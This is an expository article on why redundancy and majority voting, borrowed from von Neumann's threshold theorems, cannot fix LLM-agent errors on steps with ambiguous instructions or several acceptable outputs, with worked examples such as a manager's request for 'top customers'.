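# When an agent's step has no well-defined correct output: ambiguous instructions and the limits of redundancy

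## What threshold theorems assume and what agents are asked to do

A threshold theorem proves that engineers can build a reliable computation of any length from components that sometimes fail, if each component fails less often than some fixed limit and the failures are not too strongly correlated. The design relies on redundancy, with several copies of a component doing the same job, and uses their agreement to remove occasional mistakes. Such theorems date from the 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes, and physicists now rely on them to design quantum computers.

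Researchers have lately applied the idea to language-model agents, programs in which an AI model works through a long task step by step. The analogy is attractive because agents make mistakes at some rate per step and long tasks have many steps. But a logic gate has one right output for each input, and much of what people ask agents to do has no single right output. If a manager writes "Send the team a list of our top customers", the message doesn't settle which list would be correct. Running the agent five times and taking a vote may then produce the same misunderstanding five times.

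### Von Neumann's construction

The first threshold theorem came from John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He supposed that every basic component of a machine (he called them organs; engineers now call them gates) gives the wrong output with some small probability ε each time it operates, independently of everything else. Without correction, these errors accumulate. In one of his examples, a circuit stores a single bit by feeding its output back into its input. With ε at 1%, a bit that starts out certain has only about a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles. That probability keeps falling towards 50%, where the circuit holds no information about the original bit.

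His cure is the majority organ, a gate with three inputs whose output is whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose that three copies of a circuit produce the same signal and that each is wrong with probability η. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is far less than η when η is small. The majority organ itself fails with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is

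ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is 1% and η is 5%, one vote lowers the error rate to 1.7% and a second lowers it to 1.1%. With further rounds, the rate settles just above 1%. Once ε reaches 1/6, the vote stops working, and each round pushes the error rate up towards one half.

A single vote at the end of a calculation is not enough because, as Claude Shannon (1958) explained in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, unreliable parts would have to take that vote too, so the machine would need votes on the votes, and so on. He called this a "Who will watch the watchman" problem. Von Neumann therefore spread the voting through the whole circuit. His first design triples the circuit at every layer and works for ε below 0.73%, but a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰ gates, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

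His second design, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. A bundle with at least 93% of its wires on counts as a 1, a bundle with at most 7% on counts as a 0, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a bank of gates called a restoring organ shuffles the wires and pulls a bundle that is nearly all on, or nearly all off, closer to that extreme. The design works for ε below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, bundles of 1,000 wires still malfunction about 3% of the time, but bundles of 10,000 do so only a few times in ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he conceded was impractical with the hardware of his day.

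*Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) gives the modern statement of the theorem. For small enough ε, any circuit of N gates has a counterpart of order N log N gates that gives the same output, except with a probability of order ε. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) recounts how later mathematicians found that the limit on ε is exactly 1/6 for gates with three inputs and rises for gates with more.

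According to the quantum threshold theorem, as stated informally in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a quantum computer with enough qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) can reliably run an arbitrarily long computation if its physical error rate is below a certain threshold. For the surface code, a leading error-correction scheme, that threshold is between 0.1% and 1%, and current devices have error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%.

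### The right answer comes first

All of these results require a definition of error. A gate's truth table provides one by pairing every combination of inputs with an output, so the correct output is fixed before the gate runs. Von Neumann treated a component as a black box equivalent to a rule for which outputs follow from which inputs. Oestereich and Galvão define a noisy gate as one that gives the correct answer with probability 1 − ε and its negation otherwise.

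Von Neumann attached two conditions to the gain from voting. The errors on the three input lines must be independent, and the three lines must all be in the same state when the network functions properly. Without these conditions, his general bound on the error rate after the operation is ε + 3η, so the guarantee gets worse with every operation. Agreement among copies is evidence of correctness only because the truth table defines one state that all of them should be in.

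He could also assume, without loss of generality, that ε is at most one half, because a gate that is wrong more often than right computes the opposite function with an error rate below one half. This reasoning requires that there be only two possible outputs and that the right one be known. Knowing that an agent usually sends the wrong list of customers does not tell anyone which list to send.

The independence requirement can be relaxed somewhat. Von Neumann assumed full independence for simplicity, though he thought it unrealistic. For cellular automata, which are machines made of many identical cells, Gács describes a weaker condition that Andrei Toom used, under which the probability that all of k given operations go wrong is at most εᵏ. This allows some dependence between errors, but a common-mode failure, in which a single cause affects every copy at once, can violate the condition.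 If one instruction in ten misleads all the copies, then five copies are all wrong one time in ten, whereas the condition with ε at 10% would allow at most one time in 100,000.

Von Neumann's method for building a multiplexed machine starts with a network that would compute the desired function if its gates were perfect. The engineer then replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. If the engineer has misunderstood which function the client wants, the machine will very reliably compute the wrong one. The theorem doesn't cover the choice of function, but working out what the client wants is often part of an agent's job.

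### From gates to steps

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and repeats its calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds persistent memory and verification to this list. A step is one unit of the agent's work, such as a database query, an edit to a file or a decision about what to do next. A step takes in the outputs of earlier steps, much as a gate takes in bits from earlier gates, so a bad output can spoil all the later steps that depend on it. Copies of a step are several runs with the same instruction. The harness can compare their outputs or put them to a vote, thus serving as the majority organ.

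The case for borrowing the theorem usually starts with arithmetic. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 300 steps it is 5%, and for 500 it is below 1%. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, compared the effect to compound interest, as reported by Computer Weekly. His example was a plan of 5,000 steps, which at the same error rate has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of a flawless run. Voting looks like the obvious solution, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to complete more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

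The arithmetic assumes that one bad step ruins the task and that no later step repairs the damage, which is fair for a puzzle but much less so for office work. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) criticises the same calculation as applied to tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. It argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the error rate on the others falls towards zero, so whether a long text is right depends on a small number of decisions. The paper leaves the extension to agents for later work, and its model is a synthesis of other people's findings that nobody has yet fitted to a benchmark. Still, many agent tasks seem to depend on a few decisions in the same way. When an agent takes 300 steps to prepare a customer list, the choice of ranking may matter more than the other 299 steps together.

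Arbuzov and colleagues also distinguish errors that vary from sample to sample, which a majority vote removes, from errors that every sample repeats, which a vote cannot remove. They have no way to predict which kind a given task will produce.

Some papers adopt the theorem's assumptions along with its conclusion. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for reliable business software, defines a model's error rate as the probability that its output differs from a "ground truth", y*. It then assumes that copies err independently, on the grounds that they run with different random seeds and sampling temperatures (settings that vary the model's choice of words). It also assumes that copies which err do not systematically converge on the same wrong answer, and cites evidence that errors on very small tasks tend to be diverse. This may well hold for small tasks that have a y*. But every copy receives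 the same instruction, whatever its seed, so if the wording favours one wrong reading, it favours that reading in every copy.

*Odds Law* (2026) presents one of its theorems as the analogue of von Neumann's for problem-solving. The quality of a verifier, a procedure that checks proposed answers, replaces gate quality, and a verifier needs something to check answers against. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a certain family of tasks with n dependent stages and no feedback on correctness, the number of model calls that sampling needs for a reliable run grows like n log n, the same rate as in Gács's statement about circuits. Each stage in that family has a correct answer by construction. The mathematics of redundancy therefore carries over to agents quite well when someone has already specified the correct output for each step.

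### Steps without a definite right output

Many of the steps in carrying out "Send the team a list of our top customers" have a well-defined correct output, or close to one. Examples include adding up one account's invoices for the year and attaching the finished file to a message. If copies of the agent make random errors on these steps, a vote should catch the errors, just as it does in a circuit.

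Deciding what "top" means is different. Customers could rank by revenue, by number of orders or by recent spending, and the rankings may have few names in common. "The team" might be the sales team or everyone who deals with accounts. The message also omits the period and the length of the list. The manager probably has a right answer to all this, but the instruction does not contain it. The intended reading is the one she had in mind. The default reading is the one a model adopts most often when it gets no further information. If nearly every copy ranks by revenue when she meant recent spending, the copies have a shared misreading, and a vote among them returns the revenue list by a wide margin. This is a common-mode failure caused by the instruction.

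A clarification, in which the agent asks the user what she wants and she replies, could settle the matter in a minute. But she may never have thought about it. In that case, there was no intended reading to recover, and the question makes her choose one.

Now suppose the manager gives a precise instruction to email the sales team a list of the ten largest customers by revenue over the past twelve months. Many different emails would still satisfy it, and together they form the acceptable set. The names could be in the message or in an attached spreadsheet, with or without the revenue figures, and any polite greeting would do. The instruction covers everything that matters to the manager, so asking her about the greeting would only annoy her.

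Results are harder to compare or mark when a step has several acceptable outputs. Five good emails may differ in every sentence, so a vote that counts exact matches has no majority even though no copy has made a mistake. An answer key (the reference answer, test suite or rubric used to mark an output) may describe only one acceptable output, so the others are marked wrong. Meyerson and colleagues counted exact matches, which suits puzzle moves. They suggest that in other settings a language model could judge which outputs are equivalent, but that judgement is another step with its own error rate.

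Other steps lack even an agreed standard of quality. For example, the manager might add "and a short note on why these accounts matter". The head of sales likes a bold note, the finance director likes a cautious one, and nobody has decided which of them the note should satisfy. Asking the manager may not help if all she wants is "a good note". The two readers would accept different sets of notes, so any error rate for this step depends on who judges the note.

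Some papers use "ambiguity" only for wording with several meanings and "underspecification" only for missing details, while others use either word for both. It is simplest to call an instruction "underspecified" whenever it does not settle what the user wants, whether because it is ambiguous or because information is missing. An ambiguous instruction is one with two or more reasonable readings, such as one that refers to "top customers". A request to email the list to a new colleague whose address appears nowhere is underspecified but not ambiguous, because its meaning is clear but it can't be carried out without the address. The precise version of the manager's request is neither ambiguous nor underspecified, even though many different emails would satisfy it.

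## Theory: what voting does when the likeliest reading is the wrong one

MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve a million-step puzzle, is the clearest application of von Neumann's idea to agents. Every step of the puzzle has one right answer, and voting on those steps works about as well as the mathematics predicts. The same mathematics predicts that when most copies misread an instruction in the same way, adding votes makes the wrong outcome more likely.

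### How MAKER works

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. No call receives the full history, so a long record of earlier moves can't interfere with its output.

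For each move, the harness collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, and its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever n is. These must therefore be the odds that the whole vote ends correctly, which makes the probability of a correct result

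pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p at 99% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. If a task has s steps and all of them must be right, it succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ.

Raising k by one divides the odds of an error at each step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this case. The task can then be about 99 times longer with the same overall reliability, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies on average, so the total number of replies grows like s log s, the rate that Zhao and colleagues proved for sampling without feedback. They also show that a perfect check on each step would remove the logarithmic factor.

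For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that made an error on the order of once in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a flawless run when k is 2 and 99.9% when k is 3. They set k to 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. To check beforehand whether errors recur in the same places, they had run the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times.

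The harness also discards replies as suspect if they are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they contributed to shared errors. When longer replies were allowed and a program repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspect replies removed some of these double errors.

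### Where the right answer comes in

The prompt contains the complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't move it. Exactly one move follows from each position. Meyerson and colleagues also decide in advance what counts as a step, and they treat two votes as the same only if they match exactly.

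The paper states informally that each step must be small enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is likelier. When there is a single rival answer, this means that p in the formula must exceed one half. If p is below one half, the formula's value falls towards zero as k grows.

The paper separates execution, which is following a plan, from insight, which is coming up with one. It leaves insight to future work because insight steps are more open-ended and may involve uncertainty that cannot be removed. In a preliminary experiment, agents voted on how to break up large multiplications, and with enough votes they got every product of two five-digit numbers right. But a product has one correct value, so the experiment doesn't show how to vote on a plan when the goal is unclear.

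*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical theory of agents that check one another's work, cites MAKER as a sign that engineers have independently reached the design its theorems support. The theory deals with messages that go missing, and would need to be extended to handle messages that are confidently wrong, such as those from an agent that has misread its instruction.

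### One ambiguous step in a hundred

Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps. On 99 of them, the instruction is clear and each copy is right 99% of the time. The remaining step is ambiguous, and 40% of copies take the intended reading while the other 60% all take the same wrong one. The manager's list of top customers could be such a step, if she meant recent spending and most copies rank by revenue. MAKER's formulas give the following results.

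| Lead required (k) | All 99 clear steps right | Ambiguous step right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 99% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2% | 2% |

Voting at k = 2 doubles the success rate because it removes nearly all the random errors from the clear steps. Raising k further gains almost nothing on those steps, and each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds against the intended reading by 1.5. At k = 10, the agent sends the wrong list 98% of the time, although it does everything else perfectly.

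The best policy here would be to vote on the clear steps and take a single reply on the ambiguous one, which would be right 40% of the time. But the harness would need a way to detect the ambiguous step, and if it had one, it could ask the manager. If the agent also had to interpret the period and "the team", each independently and with the same 40–60 split, a single copy would get all three right 6% of the time. Voting at k = 3 would cut that to about 1%.

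All this depends on the 60% agreeing on the same wrong reading. If they split evenly among three wrong readings, the intended reading would be the most common, and a large enough vote would select it. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer that appears only 20% of the time wins because the wrong answers are all different.

Something similar happened on move 10,241 of the MAKER run, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the sample replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, both wrong candidates mistake the first disk in one list for the top disk. They then choose the same illegal move but write down the resulting position differently. Votes had to match exactly, so the votes for this misreading were split between two candidates. The right answer was pulling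 ahead anyway, but if an instruction had only one tempting misreading, the wrong votes would not be split.

With enough copies, a vote returns the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how quickly this happens. If there are A possible answers and the most common one leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote among K independent copies returns the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). On the ambiguous step, where the margin is 20 percentage points, a vote among 300 copies would return the misreading at least 99.7% of the time.

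Voting can still be worthwhile on average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and voting raised this to 45%, with little further gain after about 64 answers. Yet for 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was correct. On many of the problems that voting got wrong, the model could produce the right answer but produced some wrong answer more often, so additional votes only lowered the chance of choosing the right one.

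*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that these two effects can make overall accuracy rise and then fall as the number of calls grows. This happens, for example, with a mixture of easy questions that the model gets right 85% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 40% of the time. Voting probably has the same effects on underspecified instructions. If a model's default reading is usually what people mean, voting will help on most instructions and make failure nearly certain on the rest.

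### Floors, ceilings and the effective number of votes

How far can voting reduce errors across many different instructions? Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give each case its own failure rate, which is the chance that a single copy gets it wrong. As the number of copies grows, a majority vote becomes certain to succeed where this rate is below one half and certain to fail where it is above. The floor under majority voting is therefore the share of cases on which a copy is wrong more often than right. (If the wrong answers scatter, a vote for the most common answer can do better.)

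A popular way to summarise shared errors is the effective number of votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where N is the number of copies and r is the correlation between the errors of two copies. The formula comes from survey statistics. Eight people in one household tend to resemble one another, so interviewing all of them tells a pollster less than interviewing eight strangers. In an example from Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. However many copies the harness runs, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, or about 3.3 in this example.

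Voting can fail on an ambiguous instruction even when the copies are independent. In the 100-step example, the copies can be completely independent of one another once the instruction is fixed, but the vote fails because each copy has a 60% chance of misreading it. Bay and Yearick show why it is misleading to blame the failure on dependence between copies. The formula describes how precisely a set of answers measures average accuracy, not which answer wins a vote. When they compared separate batches of answers to the same problem, the dependence between answers was almost zero (0.0007). The large correlations appeared only when they pooled easy problems with hard ones.

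Even across many instructions, the correlation between copies doesn't determine the floor on the error rate under majority voting. Two agents, A and B, could each have a single-copy error rate of 20%. For A, one instruction in 17 misleads every copy, and on the rest each copy errs independently 15% of the time. For B, half of the instructions never cause an error, and on the other half each copy errs independently 40% of the time. The correlation between two copies is 0.25 for both agents, so both have the same effective number of votes, at most four. But as more copies vote, A's error rate approaches 1/17, or about 6%, while B's approaches zero.

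| Copies voting | Agent A's error rate | Agent B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 12% | 18% |
| 101 | 6% | 1% |
| No limit | 6% | 0% |

Someone who tried three copies would conclude that voting suits agent A better, and with 101 copies the opposite is true. Anchan and Sen derive the full range of floors that are compatible with a given error rate ε and correlation r. It runs from zero to

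rε(1 − ε) / (rε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

If a single copy of an agent errs 20% of the time and the correlation between copies' errors is 0.25, voting could raise the error rate to as much as 31%, even with unlimited votes.

A small test can show that a majority vote of three replies is more accurate than a single reply. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) considers marking two replies to each of many questions with known answers. If pairs with exactly one right reply are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong replies, the majority of three is sure to be more accurate. Agents A and B both pass, with 24% of pairs split and 8% both wrong. But the test needs an answer key, which an underspecified instruction may not have.

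Instead of voting, the harness could ask another model to judge the copies' answers, or pick the copy that reports the most confidence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any such method, including voting. If b is the share of cases in which all the copies are wrong, a method that selects one of their answers can be right in at most 1 − b of cases, because when all the copies are wrong there is no right answer to select.

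On the ambiguous step above, this ceiling is high. The chance that ten copies all misread the instruction is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the list the manager wants is almost certainly among the ten. A vote will probably discard it, but she would recognise it if the agent showed her the alternatives. If only one copy in 1,000 takes the intended reading, all ten misread the instruction 99% of the time, and the right list is rarely among the alternatives. She would then have to notice that something was wrong and explain what she meant.

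Chen also proves that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine b. When 67 models attempted 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The measured figure is quite uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems.

In another experiment, Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. Part of the difference is surely that, in a large group of models, at least one will guess correctly from a short list. But many agent tasks come without such a list, so a low failure rate on a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to how often all the copies will fail on the same task.

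### Remedies that might change the default reading

Common proposals for making votes more reliable include dividing the work into finer steps, varying the prompt and mixing different models. All three can reduce random errors, but to correct a vote on an ambiguous step, they would also have to make the intended reading more common than any other.

Finer steps don't generally do this. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried MAKER-style voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. They again put the strategy in the prompt and gave each move to a separate call. Most moves almost never went wrong, but on a few hard ones OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and its copies converged on the same wrong move. With voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour and 16% of those with 12.

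When copies disagree about a move, Pushkin and Abbé's system gives the model more context by having it play eight moves ahead, so that an early mistake may lead to a visible contradiction. This raised success to 100% with 11 pieces and to 56% with 12. But a misread instruction often leads to no contradiction. An agent that mistakenly ranks customers by revenue can sort the list, format it and send it without hitting an error.

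Splitting "prepare the list" into "choose a measure" and "sort by that measure" moves the ambiguity into a smaller step but adds no information about what the manager wants. It may even remove some, because a call given only its own step lacks last week's email, in which she worried about customers who had stopped buying. The advantage of the split is that the harness can ask her which measure to use.

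Varying the prompt is more promising in some cases. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing for errors that one particular wording triggers. If most copies rank by revenue only because of an accident of phrasing, other phrasings may lead more copies to rank by recent spending, and the pooled vote could change. But a faithful paraphrase of "our top customers" is just as ambiguous as the original, and an unfaithful one, such as "our highest-revenue customers", adopts the default reading before the vote begins.

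*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that in a large vote, more varied sampling helps only if it makes the right answer the most common one, and can hurt if it makes the right answer less common than a wrong answer. Varied sampling is better suited to systems that can recognise a right answer, since they need it to appear only once.

Nitarach tested varied prompts on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. With one standard prompt, the system solved 39.3 on average. It solved 38 with an equal mix of four problem-solving strategies and 40 with each of two milder mixes. These scores all fall within the 34 to 42 range of the 21 standard runs, so there is no sign of a benefit. In some cases the right answer was among the eight but lost the vote to a more common wrong one.

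Nitarach's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, so variety had nothing to improve. But the formula used to estimate the correlation on each problem reduces to −1/(N − 1) whatever answers the model gives, so the negative correlations are not evidence about the errors. Because the problems had definite answers, the experiment fairly tests whether varied prompts reduce ordinary mistakes in mathematics, but it can't show what paraphrasing would do to an ambiguous request.

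Mixing models is the most likely way to change the result, because different models can have different defaults. Pushkin and Abbé found that the moves that defeated one model were largely different from those that defeated another, so a mixed group might outvote each member's mistakes. With an ambiguous message, this works only if most members' defaults match what the sender meant. If two of three models default to revenue, the vote will still return the revenue list. Models trained on much the same text may well all take "top" to mean revenue.

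Li and Hai (2026) report in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that, on yes-or-no judgements, repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, while models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6 on their measure. According to their formula for this kind of correlation, a committee of unlimited size whose members are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time, so adding new model families would remove less than a third of a single member's errors.

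None of the three remedies gives the agent any new information about what the manager wants. Even a little such information can have a large effect. Suppose the agent can see an old report in which she ranked customers by recent spending, and this raises the share of copies that choose the intended reading from 40% to 60%. With k at 10, the 100-step task would then succeed 98% of the time instead of 2%.

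## Theory: what counts as an error when several outputs are acceptable

Voting can go wrong even when most copies of an agent do good work, because their good outputs may differ. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in his October 2016 essay *Reliability Amplification*, where he wanted to turn an agent that usually behaves well into one that does so more reliably. He pointed out that a majority vote normally relies on all the working copies agreeing on a unique correct answer, but an agent may have a range of correct answers.

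### Good answers that don't match

In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random among the 100, so a single copy is wrong 1% of the time. A majority vote of three logic gates with that error rate would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of this agent give three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. More copies don't help, because a vote that counts exact matches treats all 100 answers alike, and the bad one still wins 1% of the time. The error rate can't fall below 1% unless copies with good answers can recognise other good answers.

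With a small change to the example, voting does much worse than a single copy. Suppose each copy gives the bad answer 2% of the time and spreads the other 98% evenly over the 99 good answers, at just under 1% each. The bad answer is now the most common, so a vote among 5,000 copies would almost always return it, although a single copy would give a good answer 98% of the time.

Christiano's remedy is approval voting. Three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The system then picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy is bad 1% of the time, two or more are bad about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano accepts that the scheme fails in those cases. Exactly one copy is bad 2.9% of the time. If approvals didn't favour good proposals over bad ones, the bad proposal would win a third of those votes,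 and the overall error rate would stay at about 1%. If the good copies recognise good proposals well enough that the bad one wins only one vote in ten, the error rate falls to about 0.3%. Repeating the procedure could lower it further.

The scheme needs copies of roughly equal ability, since a bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion and exploit flaws they can't see. Discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the problem. Christiano counts a copy as good only if it behaves well on every input, and he treats inputs that mislead most copies as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. Approval voting therefore doesn't protect against a shared misreading. If nearly every copy takes "top customers" to mean those who bring in the most revenue, the copies will approve one another's lists.

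### Plans that only one copy can continue

Agents usually make a series of decisions, and Christiano explains why holding a new vote at each one can fail. Suppose that three copies are preparing a presentation about the manager's customers. One plans to organize it by region, another by product and the third by timeline, and each proposes an opening slide that fits its plan. All three plans are good. But once the harness picks the slide about regions, only the copy that proposed it knows the rest of the plan. If that copy goes wrong on the fifth slide, the others can't take over, because they don't know what was supposed to come next.

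The redundancy is lost after a single step. Over 100 steps with a 1% chance of error each, three copies that could correct errors by majority vote at every step would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a single copy.

Christiano's solution is a consensus state. The copies must be able to form together any plan that one copy could form privately, so that any of them can continue the work. MAKER meets this requirement easily because no call has a private plan. For the presentation, the copies would have to agree on an outline and write it down in enough detail for each of them to follow.

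Voting separately on the parts of an output can also produce something that no copy proposed. Say the manager asks three copies to book a meeting. They suggest Monday at ten in room A, Monday at two in room B, and Tuesday at ten in room B, and all three slots are free. Two copies chose Monday, two chose ten o'clock and two chose room B, so the vote selects Monday at ten in room B, which someone else may have booked.

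### Correct programs that outvote one another

Software engineers had a similar problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a voter compares the outputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in 1989 that correct versions can disagree so much that the vote fails, and named this the consistent comparison problem. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation*, explains how the problem arises.

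Suppose a furnace controller must cut the fuel if the temperature is above 800°C, and otherwise open a vent if the pressure is above 2 bar. Three correct versions do their arithmetic slightly differently, so their results differ in the last few decimal places.

| Version | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 799.999 | 2.0001 | Open the vent |
| 2 | 799.998 | 1.9999 | Do nothing |
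| 3 | 800.001 | Not checked | Cut the fuel |

The furnace is so close to both limits that any of these actions would be acceptable, but no two versions agree, so the voter has no majority. If there were only the temperature limit, there would be just two possible actions, so at least two versions would agree, and outvoting the third would do no harm.

Rounding only moves the problem. Rounding to the nearest degree makes all three temperatures 800, but values close to 800.5 can still disagree, since 800.499 becomes 800 and 800.501 becomes 801. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved that no rule works if each version applies it to its own value without seeing the others. Such a rule would have to give the same result for any two neighbouring numbers, so it would give the same result for 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on for every number, which would make the comparison useless.

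The textbook chapter attributes the problem to the specification. To allow only one valid output for each input, a specification would have to define every calculation down to the last bit, which is probably impossible. Faultless versions can therefore produce different outputs, and a system that votes on them can fail where any one version would have worked alone. This has happened in several experiments with N-version programs.

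How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the program stores. A controller that uses only the latest reading recovers once the readings move away from the limit. Versions that choose an aircraft's flight mode by its height may briefly choose different modes, but they agree again as they take new measurements. For such cases, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson suggested a confidence signal, which a version sends to the voter when a comparison was too close to trust. The voter then temporarily ignores that version. An agent could flag a close choice between two interpretations of an instruction in the same way, and if every copy raised the flag, that would be a good time to ask the user.

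If one version concludes that a sensor has failed and ignores it from then on, while the others keep using it, their outputs may differ indefinitely even though none of them is faulty. The only practical response is to switch to a backup or fail-safe system. Copies of an agent that run separately and choose different measures for "top customers" have much the same problem, because everything each copy does later follows from its own choice.

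### Four definitions of error

When acceptable outputs can differ, an error rate means little until someone decides what counts as wrong. Suppose 100 copies of an agent carry out the manager's original request to send the team a list of top customers. Sixty rank the customers by revenue, 30 by number of orders and 7 by recent spending, and the other 3 send corrupt files. Each readable list is ranked correctly by the measure its copy chose.

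If an error is a mismatch with the answer key, and the key ranks by revenue, the error rate is 40%. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses this kind of definition. If an error is an output outside the acceptable set, the rate is 3%, because all three rankings follow reasonable readings of "top" and only the corrupt files are wrong. If an error is a mismatch with the intended reading, and the manager meant number of orders, the rate is 70%.

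Someone who doesn't know what she meant can still calculate an expected mismatch, which averages over the possible readings according to how likely each one is. Suppose that an observer who has seen many similar requests puts 50% on revenue, 40% on orders and 10% on recent spending. From this observer's point of view, a revenue list has a 50% chance of being wrong, an orders list 60% and a recent-spending list 90%, while a corrupt file is certainly wrong. The expected error rate of a single copy is

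0.60 × 50% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.07 × 90% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 57%.

A plurality vote, which returns the most common output, picks the revenue list. The agent could also ask the manager, learn that she meant orders, and send her the orders list.

| What counts as an error | One copy | After a vote | After asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the answer key | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Outside the acceptable set | 3% | 0% | 0% |
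| Mismatch with the intended reading | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Expected mismatch | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The vote produces the same file in every row, but the error rate for that file is 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the definition of error. When the agent asks the manager, she gets the list she wanted, but a grader using the answer key marks it wrong because the key's author assumed she meant revenue. A benchmark with a fixed key can therefore penalise an agent for finding out what its user wants.

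Expected mismatch depends on how likely the observer thinks each reading is. An observer who put 60% on orders, 30% on revenue and 10% on recent spending would estimate the error rate at 63% for a single copy and 70% after the vote. This observer and the original one would disagree about whether voting helps, even with the same data about the agent. For the original observer, no list can have an expected error rate below 50% without more information, because even the likeliest reading is only 50% likely. That floor comes from the ambiguity of the request, so a better agent could lower it only by learning more about what the manager wants. Asking her could reduce the expected error rate by up to 50 percentage points, but it would interrupt her.

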